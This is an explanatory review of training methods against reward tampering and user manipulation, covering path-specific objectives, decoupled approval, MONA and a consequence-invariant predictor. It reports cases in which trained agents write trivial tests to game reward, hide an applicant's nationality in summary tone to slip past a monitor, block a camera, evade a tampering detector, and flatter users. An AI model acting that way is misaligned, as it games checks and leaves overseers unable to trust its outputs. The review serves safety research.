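Once the developer has chosen the delicate state $Z$, the calculation needs a default value $\bar{z}$ for it at each later step. Suppose that at time $t$ the delicate state is $z_t$ and the robust state, which is everything the agent may freely influence, is $s_t$. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the delicate state $n$ steps later, and compare them with ordinary training:

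| Method | Value used | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar{z} \sim p_{\bar{\pi}}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted policy $\bar{\pi}$ acts from now on |
| State baseline | $\bar{z} \sim \hat{p}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | The state follows a rule $\hat{p}$ that the designers choose |
| Fixed state | $\bar{z} = z_t$ | The state stays as it is |
| Ordinary training | $\bar{z} \sim p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | The agent's own policy $\pi$ acts, with all its effects |

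The distribution in the first row comes from simulating the trusted policy step by step:

$$p_{\bar{\pi}}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t) = \sum \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} p(s_{t+i+1}, z_{t+i+1} \mid s_{t+i}, z_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\, \bar{\pi}(a_{t+i} \mid s_{t+i}, z_{t+i}).$$

The sum runs over every sequence of actions and states that ends in $z_{t+n}$.

For a chatbot, a policy baseline could mean training a copy of the next version on replies from an older model the developer trusts. For a state baseline, the developer could assume that the parameters will shift about as much as in past updates. For a fixed-state baseline, the developer would assume that the next version will be the same as the present one. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. They offer the other two as heuristics.

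The researchers tried all three baselines in a simulated recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever topics it shows them. The policy baseline recommended topics at random, the state baseline slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the fixed baseline used the users' initial preferences. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead, and none added more than 15% to the training time. But the researchers had access to every user's exact preferences in the simulation, which real developers don't have.

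The baselines must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. Suppose the developer estimates the default parameters from the training log after the assistant's reply has entered it. A flattering reply then moves the estimate towards lenience, the assistant gets credit for that movement, and the instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the parameters returns. This would be an easy mistake to make, because the log is the obvious source for an estimate.

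The baseline also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is learning. If it does, the objective changes as the agent learns, and the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply. Taylor's paperclip machine used its own behaviour as the baseline, and no single action was optimal.

### A baseline that favours flattery

A baseline can meet both conditions and still produce the behaviour the developer wanted to prevent. In the worked example, the PSO made the assistant answer plainly because the default was a plain reply. Other defaults give other scores:

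| Default first reply | Later parameters used | Score of plain | Score of flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strict | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | Lenient | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Either, with equal probability | Half strict, half lenient | 1.45 | 1.55 |

If the default is flattery, the assistant flatters the user even without an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the parameters. There is no ICI because the calculation uses lenient parameters whatever the assistant says. The assistant therefore expects a lenient successor, which does best with a user who has already been flattered. The user then gives a glowing rating, the developer trains on it, and the successor turns out to be lenient. An auditor who checked only for an ICI would not detect this problem.

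Even choosing the default at random can lead to flattery here. If the default parameters are lenient with probability $q$, a plain reply scores $1.5 - 0.1q$ and a flattering one scores $1.3 + 0.5q$, so the flattering reply scores higher whenever $q$ is more than one third.

The fixed-state baseline depends on the assistant's current state. If a bad update has made the current version lenient, the calculation uses a lenient successor too, and the assistant keeps flattering. The developer could instead fix the parameters at those of an older, strict version, but as the real system changed, the scores would apply to a successor that no longer resembled it.

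Bob's case shows a similar problem with people. If he already believes conspiracy theories when the system is introduced, and the system judges everything by his initial standards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to recover, it will try to make him a believer again. With inaction as the policy baseline, the system would use the standards Bob would have after returning to normal, so it would stop promoting the theories to him.

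Inaction is not always a safe baseline either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the system's encouragement, he never tries, so in the baseline he still wants to be a poet. A system that scores outcomes by those baseline preferences will push him into poetry and make him miserable. It changes what Derek wants even though its objective doesn't reward it for doing so.

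It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a chatbot. A user who gets an empty reply will probably rate it badly, and that rating affects training. The paper assumes that an inaction policy exists but acknowledges that defining one can be hard in practice. A more workable default might be to leave the conversation out of the training data and ask what the next version would have been like.

### What experiments can and cannot identify

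A developer with a graph and a baseline still needs to calculate the sizes of the path-specific effects. Only some of these effects can be calculated from experiments, however many the developer runs. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows how to tell from the graph which ones can.

In one example, patients take AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. The drug, the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers all directly affect survival, but the headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

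Suppose researchers want to know how AZT affects survival if patients take only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The answer depends on both the pneumonia a patient would have on AZT, which affects survival directly, and the pneumonia the same patient would have off AZT, which determines the antibiotics. As with Dawid's aspirin, no experiment can show both in one patient. Researchers can answer the corresponding question about painkillers because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so only the headaches patients would have without AZT matter.

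Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. In general, for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along a set of permitted arrows, a variable $W$ other than $X$ is a recanting witness if the graph has all of these:

- a permitted path from $X$ to $W$
- a permitted path from $W$ to $Y$
- another path from $W$ to $Y$ that includes a cut arrow.

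Experiments cannot identify the effect if there is a recanting witness, but they can if there is none and every variable has its own independent noise. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the same criterion. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reverse it, writing that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. Their conclusion about effects over several steps is still correct, because the robust state at the next step is a recanting witness in their graph.

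In their proof, Avin and colleagues construct two models in which a cause $Z$ affects a variable $R$. In both, $R$ equals 1 two thirds of the time when $Z = 0$ and one third of the time when $Z = 1$, so every experiment gives the same results. But changing $Z$ changes $R$ for everybody in the first model and for only a third of the population in the second. When they add two variables that make $R$ a recanting witness, the path-specific calculation gives the outcome a probability of 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

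#### The conversation as a recanting witness

The worked example has no recanting witness, because the rating affects later reward only through the parameters, and the later conversation affects later reward only along permitted paths. The developer could therefore measure the score of flattery by training a version on ratings of plain replies and letting it talk to users who have been flattered.

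If the developer also trains on how the user responds to the first reply, the later context, $C_2$, affects the next reward both directly and through the parameters. The PSO permits only the direct path, so $C_2$ is a recanting witness. To score flattery, the developer needs to know how the same user would have responded both to flattery and to a plain reply.

Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each user has a personal version of the assistant, which becomes lenient if the user's response is pleased and strict if it is not. Half of all users are pleased by a plain reply, and half by a flattering one. For the later reward, a pleased user counts as a flattered one, and a user who isn't pleased counts as one who got a plain reply. The score of flattery, with a plain reply as the default, depends on who the pleased users are:

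| Users whom flattery pleases | Average later reward | Score of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| The same users whom a plain reply pleases | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Unrelated to those whom a plain reply pleases | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Exactly the users whom a plain reply does not please | 0.45 | 1.25 |

All three rows fit every experiment the developer could run. The developer can still put bounds on the score, since the first and last rows are the extremes. These bounds wouldn't be enough to settle a closer case, but they are enough here, because a plain reply scores $1.0 + 0.75 = 1.75$, more than flattery can score in any row.

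The developer gets the middle row by assuming that the two responses are independent. Statisticians often make such assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), for example, describes a method that identifies nested counterfactuals by assuming that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. Experiments can't test the developer's assumption directly, and it is doubtful here, since some people are easier to please than others whatever they read.

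A simulator like the one Farquhar and colleagues use avoids the difficulty because it can replay the same user with the same random numbers after each reply. But one simulator could follow the first row of the table and another the last, and both would match all the data from real users. A simulator gives a definite score only because its builder chose how the two responses are related.

Stronger assumptions about the functions can also help. Avin and colleagues note that a recanting witness is not a problem in linear models. Another option is to define path-specific effects differently. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) gives a definition under which experiments can identify these effects even when there is a recanting witness. A developer who used that definition would need a new proof that it removes the incentive, because Farquhar and colleagues'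 proof uses Pearl's definition.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals and covers only effects that future randomised trials could test. Developers can run such trials more easily than most, because software can show a user one reply and put something else in the training set. If the assistant flatters one user and trains on a different user's response to a plain reply, the two users' responses are independent and the middle row is correct by design.

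Sharing one model among millions of people would also make the problem smaller. The default parameters would then depend on the share of users who like plain replies, which an experiment can measure, and hardly at all on any one person. This works only if users respond independently, so it would fail if a news event put everyone in a bad mood.

Hidden causes can create the problem even where no single variable is a recanting witness. If an agreeable temperament makes some users both rate replies highly and continue the conversation warmly, the rating and the later conversation share a cause that the developer can't see. The computer scientist Ilya Shpitser generalised the criterion in 2013 (*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, 2025). His version treats variables that share hidden causes as a group, so the rating and the conversation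 together would act like a recanting witness, and even the simple worked example would be unidentifiable.

### Estimating how people would have changed

To use a policy baseline for users' preferences, a developer has to predict how those preferences would change under a recommender the users have never used. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to learn to predict these changes from records of what users saw and clicked.

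They simulated the users, so they knew the true preferences. They trained and tested a neural network on 10,000 ten-step interaction histories to predict a user's next preferences from past clicks. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so they trained the network by converting its predicted preferences into predicted clicks and comparing these with the actual clicks. They could then use the network to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender.

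Their ideal baseline was how preferences change in people who can see all the available content and choose freely. No such people exist, so they used a recommender that picks content at random. They scored each recommender by the value of the items users clicked, judged by three sets of preferences: the ones users actually developed, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had under the random recommender.

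| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender got more engagement by changing users so that they made choices their earlier selves would have disliked. Training on all three scores largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement.

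The added scores resemble a fixed-state baseline and a policy baseline, but the method is not a PSO. It still rewards actual engagement, so the recommender can gain by changing users' preferences. The recommender is also scored on items that users with altered preferences chose to click.

For those results, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with the true model of the users. They then repeated the experiment with the learned model, which ranked the recommenders correctly but got some of the scores badly wrong. For a recommender trained only for engagement, it estimated a score of 1.48 by the random-recommender preferences, when the true score was −1.83. Developers can use these estimates to tell which of two recommenders is worse. A PSO needs more accurate estimates, because training uses them to choose among individual actions, and an agent under strong optimisation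 may seek out the cases where they are too high.

The method also needs an assumption about how preferences turn into clicks. It still worked reasonably well when Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat incorrect assumption. With real users, though, a developer could compare the predictions only with clicks, not with the preferences themselves.

### What ratings leave out

A chatbot developer also needs to know how each user would have rated a different reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why estimates from ordinary preference data may be wrong. Users often write the prompts and then judge the replies, so the same trait can affect both. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, get replies full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their ratings may wrongly predict that other people like jargon too.

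Flattery could have the same problem. People who want reassurance may write prompts that draw flattering replies and then rate those replies highly. In the log, flattery would then seem to raise other people's ratings more than it does. A developer who used the log to estimate the default parameters, meaning those the next version would have had under plain replies, would get them wrong.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some labellers judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the most extreme condition, each group had judged only its own type of prompt. Three reward models then predicted what each group would prefer on the other group's prompts. All three were right slightly less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data mixed the groups and prompts more evenly. The data also recorded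 what each labeller was judging, an advantage that real developers usually lack.

Another of their experiments is relevant to the plan to separate a user's understanding from feeling flattered. They trained reward models on replies scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated. Models trained at a correlation of 0.6 were 67.8% accurate on similar data, but only 59.7% accurate when the correlation became negative. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. If helpful replies also tend to be flattering, ratings will be similarly poor evidence of which quality users are responding to.

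As a remedy, they recommend changing how developers collect data. Ideally, a developer would assign prompts and replies at random to a representative group of people. Asking users to explain their ratings would also help.

### Tracing one reply through later training

The last thing to estimate is how a single reply changes the next version of the model. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) study this for reinforcement learning where each version of a model generates the next one's training data. They ask how the final model would differ without one training sample, which is close to using "leave this conversation out" as the baseline.

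A sample can matter in two ways. Its *optimization effect* is the change it makes to the parameters, which later training steps carry forward. Its *sampling effect* arises because a model with different parameters behaves differently and so collects different data in later rounds. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the estimated change in the parameters from removing the sample, after update $j$ of round $t$. In the rounds after the one that used the sample,

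$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)} \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)} \Delta_t^{(0)}.$$

Matrix $A$ carries the parameter change through one more training step. Matrix $B$ adds the effect of different data, which depends on how much the parameters had changed when the round began. Multiplying the final parameter change by the gradient of a target, such as expected reward, gives the sample's estimated influence on that target.

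Measuring a training sample's effect over more updates can change whether it appears helpful or harmful. In a simulated moon-landing task, some samples seemed harmful to the next update but improved the final policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining models without certain groups of samples and comparing the results with the predictions. On two simulated walking robots, the rank correlations were 0.192 and 0.218, where 1 is perfect. A simpler method that ignores how training unfolds had correlations of 0.055 and 0.138. Without the sampling effect, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.191 and 0.218. But the test covered only two rounds of training, which gives changes in the data little time to build up, and Liu and colleagues say the sampling effect may not always be small.

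They also used the version without the sampling effect, which takes less compute, on the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B. They trained the model for several rounds, estimated each sample's influence, then went back to the start and trained again without the most harmful samples. This reduced the model's toxic output more than three times as fast as standard training.

A developer could try to build a PSO in the same way. After a trial run, they would estimate how much of each reply's later reward came through the parameters, subtract that amount, and train again from the start. If leaving out the flattering conversation would have kept the assistant strict, the subtraction would give flattery its PSO score of 1.3.

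The estimates are not yet suited to correcting the score of every reply. Correlations of around 0.2 are enough to discard some bad samples, but they would make these corrections noisy. The method assumes that small changes in the data have proportionally small effects, while flattery in the worked example is advantageous only when the user and the parameters change together. The method also assumes that later data depends only on the model's parameters. The toxicity test had no users to change, because a classifier supplied the rewards, but a flattered customer would still remember the flattery after the developer had reset the model for its second run.

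Nobody appears to have published a PSO for a large language model, although some existing training methods fix a baseline implicitly.

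## Training methods that remove particular paths

Many of these methods come from research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways an agent can do this. It can change the reward function, by editing the function's code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also give the function false information without changing it, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. A chatbot that made users easier to please would be changing its reward function, because users' ratings train the reward model. If it made a wrong answer look right, it would be giving the function false information.

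Let $M_t$ be the reward function at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state of the world, so that the reward is $R_t = R(S_t; M_t)$. The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the world, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. But the diagram also has the path $A_1 \to M_2 \to R_2$, along which the action affects the reward by changing the reward function. Most of the methods below remove this path only when calculating the score, as a path-specific objective (PSO) does, so the real reward function can still change.

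To deal with false information, designers can reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera will see a diamond, but if it predicts its surroundings well, it won't believe one is there. This creates a new path through later training, because the agent's actions can affect the model that forms its beliefs.

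### Judging the future by today's reward function

Under Schmidhuber's proposal, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, an agent at time $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; M_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; M_t).$$

Using the present reward function throughout the calculation removes the arrow from each later reward function to the reward at that time. It also implies a fixed-state baseline.

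A longer path remains, $A_1 \to M_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, so an agent that plans for later changes has a reason to prevent them. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, only the agent that ignored later changes let the user correct it.

Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one version for every purpose. An agent that takes later changes into account will protect its reward function from accidents, while an agent that ignores them will let users make corrections. Ignoring later changes also requires weaker assumptions, because an agent that plans for them might tamper with its reward function just to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

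Neither version would stop the assistant in the worked example from flattering, because the rule for scoring replies never changes. Flattery scores highest whether the assistant expects training to make it lenient or expects to choose lenient replies itself. In the second case, it flatters even though it has no incentive to influence its parameters.

Both kinds of agent can also undo their own work. For example, an agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then pull them out to make room for diamonds once its reward function has changed.

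### Learning a reward function without steering it

An agent that planned for changes to its reward function could avoid this waste, but it might also try to choose those changes. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask which learning processes an agent cannot steer.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so it gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. They call this second kind of process *riggable*.

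An agent that can rig its learning may accept a result that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose that visiting the mother lowers the child's reward by 2, whichever career the child ends up in. Skipping the trip would be better for someone who wants to be either a banker or a doctor. But the child makes the trip, because visiting the mother gives $10 - 2 = 8$ and asking the father gives only 1.

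A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn. This still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It does this because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win whether or not it swaps them.

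Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the probability it gives to each reward function $R$, after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the environments the agent might be in. The environment fixes the right reward function, and the history only provides evidence about which environment it is. In the diagram, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment instead of the history, so no path leads there from the agent's actions.

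Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In *direct learning*, the agent's objective is the reward function the user intends, $M_*$, and the agent treats everything the user provides as evidence about $M_*$. This removes the arrow from feedback to reward. Direct learning needs no default policy, because the agent cannot change what $M_*$ is. The agent's actions still affect the feedback, and therefore what later versions learn. Under suitable assumptions, though, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

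Nobody observes $M_*$, so the designers have to specify how feedback relates to it. If they assume that ratings are always sincere, the agent will take a flattered user's high rating as evidence that the user wants flattery. If they assume the wrong kinds of error, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

*Counterfactual reward* does not require specifying this relationship. The agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde{M}_t)$, where $\tilde{M}_t$ is the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting all along. The method evaluates the real states with a reward function from this hypothetical history, which makes it a policy baseline. On the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

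The real reward function still changes in response to what the agent does, but the agent may ignore those changes. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a user complains, and the developer corrects the reward model. If the safe policy would never have given that advice, the correction does not occur in the imagined history, so the chatbot's objective stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining approaches so that the agent plans for what it might learn about its reward function but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the process caused trouble, users could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them. But an agent that benefits from information may get it by objectionable means, such as interrogating the user.

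#### Freezing a model of what people want

The 2021 paper that introduced the recommender example also proposed a simpler remedy. The designers train a separate model of users' preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. This removes the arrow from users' current opinions to the reward, and the baseline is the opinions the model learned. In the recommender example, posts get the same scores as under the PSO, because neither method counts clicks that come from changed opinions.

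Posts still change users' actual opinions. If the developer later retrains the preference model on new clicks, the posts influence that model too, but a diagram of the frozen model has no arrow for this influence. Never retraining the model avoids this problem, but the recommender then relies on outdated preferences.

### Scoring an action the agent does not take

An agent may also be able to tamper with whatever carries its feedback, however good the reward function is. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assume that it can. In their method a supervisor scores actions by how good they would be overall, including their long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate score. Each round of training has four steps:

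1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from its policy. The query is another action it might have taken.
2. The agent carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$ and may corrupt the feedback.
3. The supervisor gives the query a score $\delta(s, k)$, and the agent receives $\delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption.
4. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the score received.

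Suppose a useful action deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent scored on its own actions gets 1 for the useful action and 10 for tampering. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers with probability $p$ receives an average of $1 + 10p$ when it asks about the useful action and $10p$ when it asks about tampering, so the useful action scores 1 more however often the agent tampers.

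The general proof separates the expected update into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The separation is valid because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, so the corruption does not depend on the query. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1. This leaves the update the agent would have received without any corruption.

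In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the action being scored to the corruption of its score. The baseline is the agent's own current behaviour. Taylor's paperclip machine used the same baseline and had no single best action. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that corruption adds the same amount to every query's score.

Flattery could break that assumption. Being flattered may lead a user to give higher ratings to flattering replies but not to plain ones, and a chatbot that flatters often would then get higher scores for flattery. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't fit their assumption. The arrow from feedback to the next parameters also remains, because the method trains on feedback.

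The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback score, so the avatar can corrupt its feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
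| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring each action by approval and ignoring later scores. Agents trained that way did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

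The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network already trained on secure rewards, so it could provide the long-term value of every action. It did not account for tampering, which is encouraging because a human supervisor may not recognise tampering either. But a human would also have to judge long-term value without that training.

### Approval without watching the consequences

*MONA* keeps the supervisor's far-sighted approval but scores the action the agent takes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, through several steps that only pay off together. At step $i$ the agent chooses its action to maximise

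$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Training then rewards a long-term plan only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

An assistant whose objective ends at its first reward has no reason to ask the user for a missing detail, because the benefit of asking comes later. Under MONA, an overseer who foresees that benefit can add it to the score as approval.

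The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares this agent's instrumental control incentives (ICIs) with those of an ordinary agent. In the diagram, action $a_i$ affects state $s_i$, which affects the rewards at step $i$ and the next state.

- *Ordinary reinforcement learning* counts every later reward. The path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ therefore passes through every later state to a utility, and the agent has an ICI on all the states and rewards from step $i$ onwards.
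- *MONA* counts only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The agent has an ICI on $s_i$ and on these two rewards. Later states and rewards do not lead to either of them, so it has no ICI on anything later.

The theorem's conclusion about later states is sound, but its wording is slightly too strong, because a path shows only that an instrumental control incentive is possible. The training method may also leave the agent with an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

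#### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and in the two that used language models they gave both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer because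 it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much. They believe this prompt affected how it learned.

The second setting was a loan office, where the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that gained 1 for each correct decision and lost 1 for each wrong one could therefore average at most 0.4 without using nationality.

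The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, and a monitor detected almost no references to nationality. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant's small margin needed careful consideration. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to its score.

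The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box. Agents trained with long horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA did not. Training with MONA also removed this behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

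In another version of the loan test, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the researchers used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. In the diagram, this kind of approval adds a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to $r^A$. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without checking how it turns out.

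#### Adding the next version's parameters

The diagram in *MONA* has no node for later training. We can add one for the next version's parameters, $\Theta_2$, with arrows from the first action and both of its rewards. $\Theta_2$ then affects later rewards through an arrow to the next action. But training happens after the overseer has scored the first action, so no path runs from $\Theta_2$ to $r_1^I$ or $r_1^A$, and the agent still has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on its next parameters.

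But every arrow into $\Theta_2$ remains. If $r^I$ is a user's thumbs-up and flattery earns it, MONA will train the next version to flatter. The paper says that MONA cannot prevent this kind of sycophancy, because the sycophancy takes only one step.

The overseer's estimate also contains a baseline, even if nobody chose one. In the worked example, the assistant's scores depend on what the overseer assumes about the next version:

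| What the overseer adds as approval | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Later reward if the next version is strict | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Later reward that will really follow | 1.5 | 1.8 |

If the overseer assumes a strict successor, the result is the same as under the PSO with a plain default. A perfectly accurate overseer predicts that flattery will produce a lenient successor and a higher reward, so the assistant flatters. There is no ICI on the parameters in any row, because the approval is a prediction that the real parameters cannot affect. The paper proves that MONA with ideal foresight finds a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. For this assistant, that policy would involve flattery, so the overseer has to judge which kinds of later reward are worth having, as well as predict them.

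The path through $\Theta_2$ returns if the overseer waits to see how the next version performs before approving the reply. It can also return in a variant of MONA that counts several steps of reward before switching to approval, if the developer retrains the model during those steps. Context swapping breaks the link by moving learners between environments so that they do not inherit the effects of their own actions.

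#### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA will miss good plans that its overseer can't understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have found it if it had been trained on an overseer's approval.

The researchers acknowledge this drawback but argue that MONA can still surpass its overseer, because recognising a good step is easier than producing one. They prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would get by taking over after the action, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. They also argue that the drawback is worth accepting only when failures would be serious and hard to detect. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

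Developers must also choose a step size. If a step is too large, the agent may carry out an entire reward hack within it, while very small steps make the agent more dependent on the overseer's foresight.

### Keeping consequences out of a training run

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and try to keep all the consequences of a system's outputs out of its training, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. It learns from a fixed dataset $D_n$, in which most text appears as a record that somebody claimed something, which leaves open whether the claim is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a chosen prior.

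A training process is called *consequence-invariant* if no part of it rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose a predictor forecasts a run on a bank, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A predictor that kept learning from its own successes would be rewarded for being right. Under consequence-invariant training, the developers may not add the bank's failure to $D_n$, use it to adjust the predictor, or use it to choose between saved versions of the predictor.

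Developers may record the bank's failure as an observation in a larger dataset, $D_{n'}$, for a separate training run. The new predictor is then trained to model why the bank failed, and the earlier forecast may be part of the reason, but nobody scores the earlier predictor on the result. The method therefore leaves intact the path from forecast to bank failure to $D_{n'}$ to the next predictor's parameters, but removes the arrows from the failure to any predictor's score.

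The training objective needs no baseline, because it assigns no value to consequences. The deployed system does have a guardrail that uses withholding the answer as a baseline, and it blocks an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm above that baseline by more than a set amount.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict well would gain nothing by making the world more predictable, because its dataset is already fixed. This argument depends on developers ignoring whether the last predictor's forecasts came true when they design the next one. That would be hard to do, since developers usually keep designs that worked.

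Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at any training step $t$:

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any band of possible predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply this by 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

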